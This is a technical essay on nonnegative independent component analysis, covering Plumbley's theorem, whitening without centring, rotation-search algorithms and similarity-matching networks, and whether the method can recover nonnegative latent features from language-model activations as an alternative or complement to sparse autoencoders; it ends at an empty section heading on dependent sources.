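# Nonnegative independent component analysis and the latent factors of language models: when the assumption of nonnegative features holds and when it fails

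## Treating a network's activations as mixtures of hidden factors

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering hidden signals from measurements that mix them together. It came from signal processing, where the signals were things like voices and brain waves. Nonnegative ICA is the version for signals that never go below zero. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face what looks like the same problem. A language model represents a piece of text as long vectors of numbers. The individual numbers rarely mean much on their own, and a popular explanation is that each one mixes many separate properties of the text. If the mixing is linear, and if a property can only be absent or present to some degree, then nonnegative ICA, or something close to it, should be able to recover the properties. Both assumptions are contested, and the second is harder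 to define than it sounds.

### Two sources, two sensors

To introduce the problem, Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, put two microphones in a room where two people are talking at once. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. Say the first records $x_1 = 2s_1 + s_2$ and the second $x_2 = s_1 + 2s_2$, or in matrix form

$$x = As, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

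The hidden signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sources, and $A$ is the mixing matrix. Each column of $A$ describes how one source affects the recordings. For example, when the first voice gets louder by one unit, the pair of recordings changes by $(2, 1)$.

To keep the arithmetic easy, let each source be either off (0) or on (2), with equal probability and independently of the other, so there are four possible observations. The last column below shows the data after a transformation explained shortly.

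| Sources $s$ | Recordings $x$ | After whitening, $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| (0, 2) | (2, 4) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| (2, 2) | (6, 6) | (2.83, 0) |

If we know $A$, we can invert it to recover the sources, for instance $s_1 = (2x_1 - x_2)/3$. In *blind* source separation, we have only the recordings and know neither $A$ nor $s$. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, compares this to solving for $a$ and $b$ given only $c = a \times b$.

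The comparison is fair, because without further assumptions the problem has no unique answer. Take any invertible matrix $B$. Then $x = As = (AB)(B^{-1}s)$, so the mixing matrix $AB$ with sources $B^{-1}s$ fits the recordings exactly as well as the truth does. With

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the impostor sources are $s_1 - s_2$ and $s_2$. Two things are suspicious about them. They depend on each other (if $s_2$ is 2, then $s_1 - s_2$ cannot be positive), and one of them sometimes equals −2. Ordinary ICA rules the impostors out on the first ground. Nonnegative ICA makes use of the second as well.

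### Whitening, and the rotation it leaves over

Correlations between the recordings narrow the search a good deal. The sources in the example are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the covariance matrix of the recordings is

$$AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Whitening is a linear transformation that turns this into the identity matrix, so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. One way to do it is to project the data onto the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and divide each projection by the square root of its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvectors lie along the two diagonals, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, and the result is

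$$z_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{3\sqrt{2}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt 2} = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each coordinate is still a mixture of both sources, but now with weights of equal size. The four observations, which were the corners of a slanted parallelogram, are now the corners of a square standing on one tip. Rotating the square by 45 degrees recovers the sources.

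Covariance cannot determine that last rotation. If $z$ has identity covariance, so does $Qz$ for every rotation $Q$, since $QQ^\top = I$. Shlens reaches the same conclusion by factoring $A$ into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation, $A = U\Sigma V^\top$. The covariance of the data is then $U\Sigma^2U^\top$, which does not contain $V$. Counting unknowns also gives this result, because a mixing matrix for $n$ sources has $n^2$ entries and the covariance matrix has only $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries, which leaves $n(n-1)/2$ rotation angles undetermined.

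Whitening removes correlation, but the whitened variables can still be dependent. In the table, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are uncorrelated, yet $z_2$ must be 0 when $z_1 = 0$, and must be 1.41 or −1.41 when $z_1 = 1.41$. ICA searches for the rotation that removes this remaining dependence.

### What ordinary ICA guarantees

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives a full proof of the theorem behind the method and credits the theorem to Comon (1994). The theorem applies to the model $x = As + \mu$, where $\mu$ is a constant offset. Suppose $A$ is square and invertible, the sources are mutually independent, none of them is constant, and at most one has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Then every other way of writing $x$ in this form with independent sources uses the same columns of $A$, up to their order and each column's scale, and the same sources, up to order, scale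 and a constant shift.

Gaussian sources are the exception because a cloud of points from two independent Gaussians of equal variance is round. Rotating it doesn't change its distribution, so no amount of data can identify the original axes. With any other distribution, the data contain evidence of the axes. In the example, each source takes two values with equal probability, whereas $z_1$ takes three values with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which is already roughly bell-shaped. Adding independent variables tends to produce bell curves, so ICA algorithms look for the rotation whose outputs are least Gaussian.

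Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data determine it up to stated ambiguities of this kind. Here, identifiability depends on the mixing being linear. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, review known counterexamples for nonlinear mixing, in which the constructed outputs are perfectly independent but still scramble the true sources. The guarantee therefore applies to a neural network only to the extent that the network's representation is a linear mixture.

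The remaining ambiguities are harmless when separating voices. The order of the sources is a matter of labelling, and their scale is a matter of units, since doubling a source and halving its column leaves the data unchanged. Most users fix the scale by giving each source variance 1, and they also subtract the mean from the data at the start. Only order and sign are then undetermined. In the example, the centred sources are ±1, so their four combinations form a square around the origin. There are eight ways to turn or flip a square onto itself, which correspond to two orders times four choices of sign.

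For the question of whether features are nonnegative, though, sign and shift are exactly what one wants to know. Ordinary ICA cannot tell a source from its negative, and centring throws away the location of zero. *Beyond the Vocabulary*, which applies ICA to a model that handles both images and text, shows what this means in practice: for each component *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) inspects the inputs at both ends and displays whichever end is easier to interpret. Nonnegative ICA whitens without centring in order to keep the zero. By a theorem of Mark Plumbley's, it is then enough, for suitable nonnegative sources, to find a rotation with no negative outputs. (The 45-degree turn above does put the square in the positive quadrant.)

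### From microphones to a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. That vector is the residual stream. It starts as a stored embedding of the token, and every layer adds to it the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

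$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k),$$

leaving out the normalisation steps.

To apply the mixing model, let $x$ be the residual stream vector at one token and one layer. Each column of $A$ is then a direction in activation space that represents some property of the text, and $s$ lists how strongly each property is present at that token. Researchers can measure $x$ but not $A$ or $s$, so the problem is blind in the same sense as before. Liu and Han (2026) use this setup in *ICA Lens*. For each layer of GPT-2 Small and two larger models, they collected a million residual stream vectors from randomly chosen token positions, rescaled each to length one, and then centred, whitened and rotated them. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 entries, so a rotation in all 768 dimensions has 294,528 free angles.

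Neighbouring tokens are related, as are neighbouring instants of a sound recording, but Forré points out that the ICA model assumes nothing about dependence between observations. It requires different sources to be independent within the same observation, which is a strong assumption for language. For example, a token in French text is more likely to carry an accent, so features for French text and for accents would be dependent. Barez and colleagues list dependence among features as one reason ICA may not fit.

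The other half of the analogy is that activations represent features linearly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $W_i$ and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's current value. The features can be complicated nonlinear functions of the text; only the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be linear. In Barez and colleagues' version of the formula, the coefficients are arbitrary real numbers, so linearity alone does not determine whether they can be negative. The evidence for linearity includes simple linear classifiers that detect many concepts from activations, and experiments in which adding a single direction changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. However, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally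 Linear* (2024) finds that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week and the months in circles, which no single direction captures. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

Unless the features' directions are orthogonal, the direction a feature adds to the activations differs from the direction along which one should measure it. In the two-microphone example, the first source adds multiples of $(2, 1)$, but the formula that recovers it weights the recordings by $(2, -1)/3$. Liu and Han distinguish the two as a "writing map" and a "reading map".

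### More features than dimensions

The theorem above assumed as many sources as sensors, but many interpretability researchers think that language models represent far more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be orthogonal, so an active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks that had to represent, for instance, 20 features in 5 dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When features were active most of the time, the network stored only the 5 most important. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, at first in antipodal pairs, with two features on one line pointing in opposite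 directions. It is less certain that large language models do the same. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because its usual symptom, neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can arise without it.

With more columns than rows, $A$ has no inverse, and whitening plus a rotation can return at most as many components as there are dimensions. Recovering all the factors therefore has to rely partly on their sparsity rather than on independence alone.

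This is the idea behind the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions while using few of them at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a version with two steps. The encoder computes a code from the activation vector, and the decoder turns the code back into an activation vector:

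$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The entries of $f$ are the latents. Each has its own column of $W_d$, called its dictionary direction, and $b_d$ is a learned baseline. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat x$ plus a penalty on the sum of the latents, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. $W_d$ corresponds to $A$ in the mixing model and $f$ corresponds to $s$, but there are usually many more latents than dimensions, and the objective includes no term for independence. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 hidden units.

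Newer suites follow the same plan. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the Qwen3 models. The dictionaries for the smallest model have about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, of which about 80 or 160 are meant to be active on a typical token. The encoder replaces the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned positive threshold and outputs zero otherwise.

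### Three meanings of "nonnegative"

"Nonnegative" can describe the hidden sources, the network's own units, or the autoencoder's code. People easily confuse these three properties, but none implies another.

To say that the sources are nonnegative is to claim that the network represents each factor with a coefficient that is zero or positive. Nobody observes this directly, and Elhage and colleagues assumed it for their synthetic data, in which each feature is either zero or uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

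*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the vector from which a language model predicts the next token is approximately $A$ times a list of log-probabilities plus an offset. The list has one log-probability for each possible value of each concept, given the text so far. Log-probabilities are never positive, so flipping their signs gives nonnegative sources. However, zero then means that a concept is certainly present, the reverse of the convention in a sparse autoencoder. The sources are also not independent, because the probabilities of a single concept's values sum to one, and the unknown offset makes it unclear where zero lies. The proof also requires that the text almost completely determine the concepts.

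The hidden units of a ReLU MLP cannot output negative numbers, whatever they represent, so their nonnegative outputs don't show that the underlying features are nonnegative. The recordings in the table, (0, 0), (4, 2), (2, 4) and (6, 6), come from sources that equal 0 or 2, but signed sources that equal −1 or 1 would produce the same recordings with the same $A$ and an offset of (3, 3). Nonnegative sources can also produce negative recordings. For example, if the off-diagonal entries of $A$ are −1 instead of 1, the sources (0, 2) produce the recordings (−2, 4).

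Whoever builds an autoencoder decides whether its code is nonnegative, and some autoencoders use signed codes. A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder cannot output a negative latent, so if a feature is meaningful in both directions, a faithful reconstruction needs a second latent for the opposite direction. Bricken and colleagues used a nonnegative code on activations taken after a ReLU, which were also nonnegative. By contrast, He and colleagues used a nonnegative code on residual streams and on attention and MLP outputs, all of which take both positive and negative values.

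Nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older method, requires the data, the dictionary and the coefficients all to be nonnegative, so it cannot be applied directly to activations with negative entries. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used a relaxed form instead, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which allows negative entries in the data and the dictionary and requires only the coefficients to be nonnegative.

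We can't infer anything about the sources from the signs of residual stream coordinates. If we ignore normalisation, no operation in the network singles out the individual axes of the residual stream. We could rotate every vector in it and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would compute exactly the same thing with different numbers, some of them with flipped signs. Likewise, in the second row of the table, both sources are nonnegative and the −1.41 comes entirely from the choice of axes.

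## Why nonnegative sources can be recovered by a rotation

After whitening, we need only find the right rotation to recover the sources. In the two-microphone example, we found it by turning the square until it sat in the positive quadrant. Plumbley (2002), in *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis*, proved that the same procedure works for any number of sources under simple conditions. It only requires checking the outputs for negative values, instead of measuring how far they are from Gaussian as in ordinary ICA.

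### The theorem

The model is $x = As$, without noise or offset. The columns of $A$ must be linearly independent, so there must be at least as many sensors as sources. Plumbley assumed equal numbers, but extra sensors are allowed because whitening can reduce the data to as many dimensions as there are sources (Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii, 2017, *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks*). The sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$ must be independent of each other. As before, we scale each one to variance 1.

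Each source must also be nonnegative and well-grounded. Nonnegative means that $\Pr(s_i < 0) = 0$. Well-grounded means that $\Pr(s_i < \delta) > 0$ for every $\delta > 0$, so the source sometimes comes as close to zero as we like. A source that is zero half the time is well-grounded, and so is an exponentially distributed one, whose density is highest at zero. A source that never falls below 1 is nonnegative but not well-grounded.

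Let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and let $y = Qs$. Plumbley's theorem is that all the outputs $y_i$ are nonnegative with probability 1 if and only if $Q$ is a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. In that case, $y$ contains the sources in some order.

The theorem doesn't need to exclude Gaussian sources separately, because a Gaussian variable is sometimes negative and the nonnegativity assumption already rules it out. With no Gaussian sources, ordinary ICA would also work. It would leave the signs of the sources undetermined, but one could apply its unmixing matrix to the uncentred recordings and flip any output that came out negative. So nonnegativity gives a simpler criterion and a definite sign, but it doesn't extend ICA to sources it couldn't already recover.

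### The proof

If $Q$ is a permutation, the outputs are obviously nonnegative. The other direction takes two steps.

Take one row $q$ of $Q$, which produces the output $y = \sum_i q_i s_i$, and suppose that it has a negative entry $q_k$. Since $s_k$ is nonnegative and varies, it exceeds some number $c > 0$ with positive probability. Each of the other sources is below $\delta$ with positive probability. The sources are independent, so we can multiply these probabilities, and there is a positive probability that all of this happens at once. When it does,

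$$y \le -|q_k|\,c + \delta \sum_{i \ne k} |q_i|.$$

We can choose $\delta$ small enough to make the right-hand side negative. An output that is never negative must therefore come from a row with no negative entries.

The last step is to show that an orthogonal matrix without negative entries is a permutation. Any two different rows $q$ and $r$ are orthogonal, so $\sum_i q_i r_i = 0$. No term of this sum is negative, so every term is zero, and no column can contain nonzero entries from two different rows. Each of the $n$ rows has at least one nonzero entry, and there are only $n$ columns, so each row has exactly one nonzero entry, in a column of its own. Since rows have length 1, that entry is 1.

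We used independence here only to conclude that, with positive probability, one source is clearly above zero while all the others are close to zero. Some dependent sources also have this property, and we return to them at the end of the section.

### Whitening without centring

To apply the theorem to recordings, we first choose a matrix $V$ such that $z = Vx$ has identity covariance. The sources have identity covariance too, so

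$$I = \operatorname{Cov}(z) = (VA)\operatorname{Cov}(s)(VA)^\top = (VA)(VA)^\top,$$

and $VA$ is orthogonal. If we then apply a rotation $W$, the outputs are $y = Wz = (WVA)s$, where $WVA$ is again orthogonal. As soon as we find a $W$ for which $y$ has no negative values, the theorem guarantees that $y$ contains the sources. We don't need to know $A$ or $s$ to check this.

We subtract the mean when we compute $V$, because covariance measures deviations from the average, but we apply $V$ to the original recordings. If we subtracted the mean from those as well, every output would average zero, and an output that varies and averages zero is sometimes negative. Every rotation, including the correct one, would then fail the test. In the earlier example, the centred data form a square around the origin, which does not fit into the positive quadrant at any angle.

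The opposite mistake is to never subtract the mean and to choose $V$ so that the average of $zz^\top$ is the identity. For sources with mean vector $m$, the average of $ss^\top$ is $I + mm^\top$, so $VA$ would not be orthogonal and the theorem would not apply.

### What a wrong rotation does

Suppose there are two sources and the rotation is off by an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, so that the outputs are

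$$y_1 = s_1\cos\theta + s_2\sin\theta, \qquad y_2 = s_2\cos\theta - s_1\sin\theta.$$

The first output can't be negative. The second is negative whenever $s_2 < s_1\tan\theta$. Let both sources be exponential with variance 1, so that $\Pr(s_2 < a) = 1 - e^{-a}$. Averaging over $s_1$ gives

$$\Pr(y_2 < 0) = 1 - \int_0^\infty e^{-s_1\tan\theta}\,e^{-s_1}\,ds_1 = \frac{\tan\theta}{1 + \tan\theta}.$$

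At 10 degrees this is about 15%, so even a modest error in the rotation produces plenty of negative values.

By contrast, sources uniformly distributed between 1 and $1 + \sqrt{12} \approx 4.46$ are independent and nonnegative and have variance 1, but they are not well-grounded. $y_2$ is smallest when $s_2 = 1$ and $s_1 = 4.46$, and even then it stays positive as long as $\tan\theta < 1/4.46$, or up to about 12.6 degrees. The same limit applies to rotations in the other direction. Every angle within 12.6 degrees of the correct one therefore passes the test, and the signs of the outputs can't be used to tell which is correct. At the edge of this range, each output contains 22% as much of the wrong source as of the right one.

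The table gives the probability that $y_2$ is negative for these two cases and for the on-off sources of the earlier example.

| Rotation error | Exponential | 0 or 2, equally likely | Uniform on [1, 4.46] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.7% | 25% | 0 |
| 10° | 15% | 25% | 0 |
| 30° | 37% | 25% | 18% |
| 45° | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Small errors are easiest to detect with the on-off sources. A quarter of the time $s_2$ is exactly 0 while $s_1$ is 2, so even the slightest rotation in this direction makes $y_2$ negative. This explains why the method would be particularly suitable for sparse sources, as Plumbley suggested.

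Well-groundedness is sufficient but not necessary. If a source has no upper limit, it can grow large enough to push an output below zero, even when the other sources never come near zero. For instance, the theorem's conclusion still holds after adding 1 to both exponential sources, but errors become much harder to see. By the same kind of integral, a 10-degree error now gives a negative output only 0.14% of the time, instead of 15%, so one could easily miss it with a modest number of observations.

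### The signs of the mixing weights

The entries of the mixing matrix $A$ can have any sign, because the proof uses $A$ only in the product $VA$, which is orthogonal regardless of those signs. A nonnegative source can therefore lower some recordings while raising others. Pehlevan and colleagues give the example of a shadow, which darkens parts of an image.

Because of this freedom, the algorithm can also handle a source that is never positive. Suppose a source equals 0 or −2 and has the column $(2, 1)$. It contributes the same amount to the recordings as a source equal to 0 or 2 with the column $(-2, -1)$. The flipped source satisfies the theorem's conditions, so the algorithm returns it, and nobody has to know in advance that a flip was needed. Each source therefore needs to stay on one side of zero and come arbitrarily close to it, but it doesn't matter which side.

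For a neural network, this means that "the network stores a nonnegative amount of direction $v$" and "the network stores a nonpositive amount of direction $-v$" are the same hypothesis. Log-probabilities, which are never positive, therefore satisfy this part of the test just as ordinary feature strengths do. A source that takes both signs still takes both signs after it is flipped. If it is also symmetric about zero, its negative has the same distribution, so no test on the data can distinguish the two.

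### How nonnegative matrix factorisation differs

Like nonnegative ICA, nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) estimates nonnegative hidden factors. *Non-Negative and Geodesic approaches to Independent Component Analysis* (Plumbley, 2002), a set of workshop slides, classifies the methods by their constraints. Ordinary ICA assumes that the sources are independent, while NMF requires both the sources and the mixing matrix to be nonnegative. Nonnegative ICA assumes that the sources are independent and nonnegative, but does not require the mixing matrix to be nonnegative.

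In NMF, one collects the recordings in a matrix $X$ and looks for nonnegative matrices $A$ and $S$ whose product is as close as possible to $X$. The method includes no assumption that the sources are independent or even uncorrelated, and as a result the answer is often not unique. Take the mixing matrix from before, with columns $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. We can rewrite the recordings as

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} s_1 + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} s_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} (s_1 + 0.2\,s_2) + \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 1.8 \end{pmatrix} s_2.$$

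All the numbers on the right are nonnegative, so this is a valid factorisation, and it fits the data exactly. However, its first source is $s_1 + 0.2\,s_2$, a mixture of the two true sources. This happens even when the true sources are independent and well-grounded. Nonnegative ICA rejects this solution because $s_1 + 0.2\,s_2$ and $s_2$ are correlated, with covariance 0.2.

Zhijian Yuan's thesis, *Advances in Independent Component Analysis and Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, also makes the point about uniqueness, but with a weaker example. Yuan inserts a matrix $D$ and its inverse between the two factors, where both $D$ and $D^{-1}$ are nonnegative. Such a matrix can only reorder and rescale the sources, which is harmless. The harmful cases are like the one above, where the inserted matrix has a negative entry but the two factors stay nonnegative.

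Ouedraogo, Souloumiac and Jutten (2010) note in *Non-negative Independent Component Analysis Algorithm Based on 2D Givens Rotations* that practitioners deal with this by adding constraints to NMF, such as sparseness or smoothness. The problem is worse in the semi-nonnegative version that researchers apply to network activations. That version puts no sign constraint on $A$, so we could replace 0.2 in the formula above with any positive number and still have a valid solution.

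### Searching for the rotation

The theorem tells us how to recognise the right rotation but not how to find it. The usual approach is to minimise the squared negative part of the outputs,

$$J(W) = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\min(0, y_i)^2\big], \qquad y = Wz,$$

which is zero exactly when all outputs are nonnegative with probability 1. Plumbley (2003), in *Algorithms for nonnegative independent component analysis*, arrived at it as a reconstruction error. Replace the negative outputs with zeros to get $y^+$, and try to rebuild the whitened data as $W^\top y^+$. Because rotations preserve length,

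$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z - W^\top y^+\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|W^\top(y - y^+)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|y - y^+\|^2 = J(W).$$

$J$ is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder that multiplies by $W$, applies a ReLU and multiplies by $W^\top$. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it has only as many latents as dimensions, orthogonal dictionary directions, and no learned baseline or sparsity penalty. Whitening and the orthogonality constraint replace the penalty.

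The minimum of $J$ is also a partial check on the model. If no rotation brings $J$ to zero on noiseless data, at least one of the assumptions is false. A minimum of zero is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, since $J$ is also zero at many wrong angles for the uniform sources above.

How sharp the minimum is depends on the sources. For two exponential sources, given that $y_2$ is negative, its size is again exponential, with mean $\sin\theta$. The objective is therefore

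$$J = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\theta + \cos\theta}\cdot 2\sin^2\theta,$$

which for small errors grows as the cube of the angle. For the on-off sources it is $\sin^2\theta$. At 10 degrees the values are 0.009 and 0.030, and at 1 degree they are 0.00001 and 0.0003. Sources that spend a good part of their time at exactly zero thus pin down the last few degrees much better.

**Nonnegative PCA.** Plumbley and Oja (2004), in *A "nonnegative PCA" algorithm for independent component analysis*, used a learning rule that updates $W$ after each observation:

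$$\Delta W = \eta\, y^+ \big(z - W^\top y^+\big)^\top.$$

The bracket contains the part of the observation missing from the current reconstruction. Each row of $W$ moves towards that remainder in proportion to its output, and rows with negative outputs don't move. The rule is nonlinear principal component analysis, an older algorithm, with the rectifier as its nonlinearity. The standard convergence proof for that algorithm assumes an odd, twice-differentiable function, and the rectifier is neither, so Plumbley and Oja could only conjecture that their version converges. According to Yuan, Mao later proved convergence for the discrete-time version under additional assumptions.

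Oja and Plumbley (2004), in *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search*, had more success with a method that follows the gradient of $J$ while keeping $W$ orthogonal. They showed that $J$ is a Lyapunov function for the resulting flow, meaning that it never increases along the path, and concluded that the method is guaranteed to find the sources. If every output is negative at the start, then $y^+ = 0$ and the gradient vanishes, but this point is a maximum of $J$, so a small disturbance is enough to escape it. In the online simulations described below, the researchers flipped the sign of any output that had never been positive.

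To keep $W$ orthogonal, one can multiply it by a further rotation at every step instead of adding something to it. With $y^- = \min(0, y)$, a step of size $\eta$ is

$$W \leftarrow \exp\!\Big(\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[y^+ (y^-)^\top - y^- (y^+)^\top\big]\Big)\,W.$$

The matrix inside the exponential changes sign when transposed, and the exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation. The matrix's entry for outputs $i$ and $j$ depends only on observations where one of the two is positive and the other negative. When both are positive, they add nothing to $J$. When both are negative, they add to $J$, but a small rotation in the plane of $y_i$ and $y_j$ doesn't change the amount, because it preserves $y_i^2 + y_j^2$.

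Plumbley also tried turning one pair of axes at a time, always choosing the pair with the strongest pull. In his slides, on a mixture of three images, nonnegative PCA ran for 200 passes through the data, pairwise rotations took 22, and a search along geodesics (the shortest paths between rotations) took about 15. Ouedraogo and colleagues refined the pairwise method by calculating each angle with a Newton step, which uses the second derivative of $J$ as well as the first. For $n$ sources and $p$ observations, one sweep over all pairs takes about $5n(n-1)p$ multiply-and-add operations, and one geodesic step takes $4n^2p$. A sweep therefore takes fewer operations than a geodesic step below five sources and slightly more above five. With 768 dimensions and a million observations, a sweep would take about 3 trillion operations, which is a small job for current hardware.

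The geodesic search does not always improve results. In *Quasi-Geodesic Neural Learning Algorithms Over the Orthogonal Group*, Fiori (2005) compared several methods on mixtures of grey-level images, and the plain gradient method did better than versions with a line search or added randomness.

Yuan and Oja adapted FastICA, a popular algorithm for ordinary ICA, to nonnegative sources. Their algorithm finds one row of $W$ at a time. Each iteration turns at least one more entry of the row, expressed in the coordinates of the true sources, into zero and keeps the existing zeros, so the whole matrix takes at most $n(n-1)/2$ iterations. However, the computation per iteration grows with the square of the number of observations, which would be a serious obstacle with millions of activation vectors.

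### One minimum, and the effect of noise

Fiori also plotted $J$ for mixtures of two images at every angle around the full circle. $J$ had a single minimum, where the images were well separated. An index that measured only separation quality had several minima, because it ignored order and sign. The comparison shows how nonnegativity removes the sign ambiguity, since a half turn from the correct solution separates the sources just as well but makes them all negative.

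He then added Gaussian noise to the recordings. When the signal was about 15 times as strong as the noise (11.64 decibels), the minimum stayed close to the right angle. When it was about 2.6 times as strong (4.18 decibels), the minimum was far from any separating angle and the recovered images looked nothing like the originals. The noise disrupts whitening. If it has variance $\sigma^2$ in every sensor, the covariance of the recordings is $AA^\top + \sigma^2 I$ instead of $AA^\top$, so the matrix $V$ that whitens the recordings no longer makes $VA$ orthogonal, and no later rotation can correct this. This limitation matters for neural networks, where the part of an activation that a linear model leaves unexplained acts as noise.

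### Networks that match similarities

Pehlevan and colleagues wanted an algorithm that a brain could plausibly run, so it had to process observations one at a time, produce nonnegative outputs, and change each connection using only the activity of the two neurons it joins. To meet these requirements, they replaced the search for a rotation with a different problem.

Rotations preserve inner products. If the columns of $H$ are the whitened observations and the columns of $S$ are the corresponding source vectors, then $H^\top H = S^\top S$. Each entry of this matrix is the inner product of two observations, which one can read as a measure of their similarity. So we know how similar any two source vectors are before we know the vectors themselves. Pehlevan and colleagues therefore look for nonnegative vectors with the same similarities:

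$$\min_{Y \ge 0}\; \|H^\top H - Y^\top Y\|_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that one adds up the squares of all the entries. The true sources, in any order, bring this to zero.

From this objective they derived a network with two layers. The lower layer whitens the signal and passes it on without subtracting its mean, as the theorem requires, although it learns its connections from deviations from running averages. The upper layer consists of rectifying neurons that receive the whitened signal and inhibit each other. At the solution, neuron $j$ inhibits neuron $i$ with strength $\langle s_i\rangle\langle s_j\rangle / \langle s_i^2\rangle$, where the brackets denote averages. This inhibition is nonzero because nonnegative sources have positive means, and so tend to overlap even when they are independent.

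For their main test, they generated sources that were zero half the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and $\sqrt{48/5} \approx 3.1$, which gives variance 1. They used 3, 5, 7 or 10 sources and 100,000 observations per run, and averaged over ten runs. The printed mixing matrix for three sources has one negative entry, −0.785. They measured error as the mean squared difference between the outputs and the true sources, matched in the best order. The baselines were online FastICA, two forms of Infomax ICA (which maximises the information that the outputs carry about the inputs), nonnegative PCA, and an offline solution of the same similarity problem. Their networks matched or beat the other online methods, and the advantage grew with the number of sources. The two-layer version beat FastICA and nonnegative PCA even when those two received pre-whitened data.

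They also recovered a mixture of two uniform and three exponential sources. In another run, they treated two weak uniform sources, with variance 0.1, as background noise. The whitening layer reduced the five recordings to three dimensions, and the upper layer then recovered the three exponential sources. Finally, they mixed four images of natural scenes, each reduced to 63 by 63 pixels, and presented the 3,969 pixels 5,000 times in random order. Their networks did much better than FastICA and nonnegative PCA on these images.

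These results are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the tests are favourable in a few ways. The synthetic sources are exactly zero half the time, which is the easy case. For the images, the researchers made the sources well-grounded themselves by shifting the brightness of each so that its minimum was zero. They also chose the learning rates by comparing the outputs with the true sources, which would be impossible in a blind problem. They tuned every method this way, but tried 32 settings for the rectifying layer and 12 for FastICA and nonnegative PCA.

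Lipshutz, Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2022), in *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis*, tried to combine whitening and rotation in a single layer. One of their two networks adds a nonnegativity constraint to the whitening objective and uses a second population of neurons to carry the inhibition. The other builds whitening into the similarity objective by replacing $H^\top H$ with $X^\top C^{+} X$, where $C^{+}$ is the (pseudo-)inverse of the covariance matrix of the recordings. The networks need two-thirds and one-third as many neurons, respectively, as the two-layer network.

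Lipshutz and colleagues tested both single-layer networks on the same kind of sparse uniform sources, 3 or 10 at a time, and on mixtures of three full-resolution images of 63,504 pixels each, with five passes through the data. The baselines were nonnegative PCA and the two-layer network. Over ten runs, both single-layer networks had larger errors than the baselines. Lipshutz and colleagues regard this as a tradeoff for using fewer neurons, and they add that nonnegative PCA has the advantage of starting with whitened data. They have no convergence proof for either network, and in the simulations they had to reset connection weights that came close to degenerating.

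Neither group tried more than ten sources, whereas even GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions. The proof relies on moments when all sources but one are near zero, which practically never occur with hundreds of sources, but the method doesn't depend on such moments when it is close to the solution. A small rotation adds a little of every other source to each output, and if it adds some share of source $j$ to output $i$, it subtracts about the same share of source $i$ from output $j$. Some outputs therefore receive negative contributions, which show up whenever the output's own source is at zero. It is less clear how well the algorithms would do from a random start in hundreds of dimensions, where each output begins as a sum of many sources and looks nearly Gaussian.

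### When the sources are dependent

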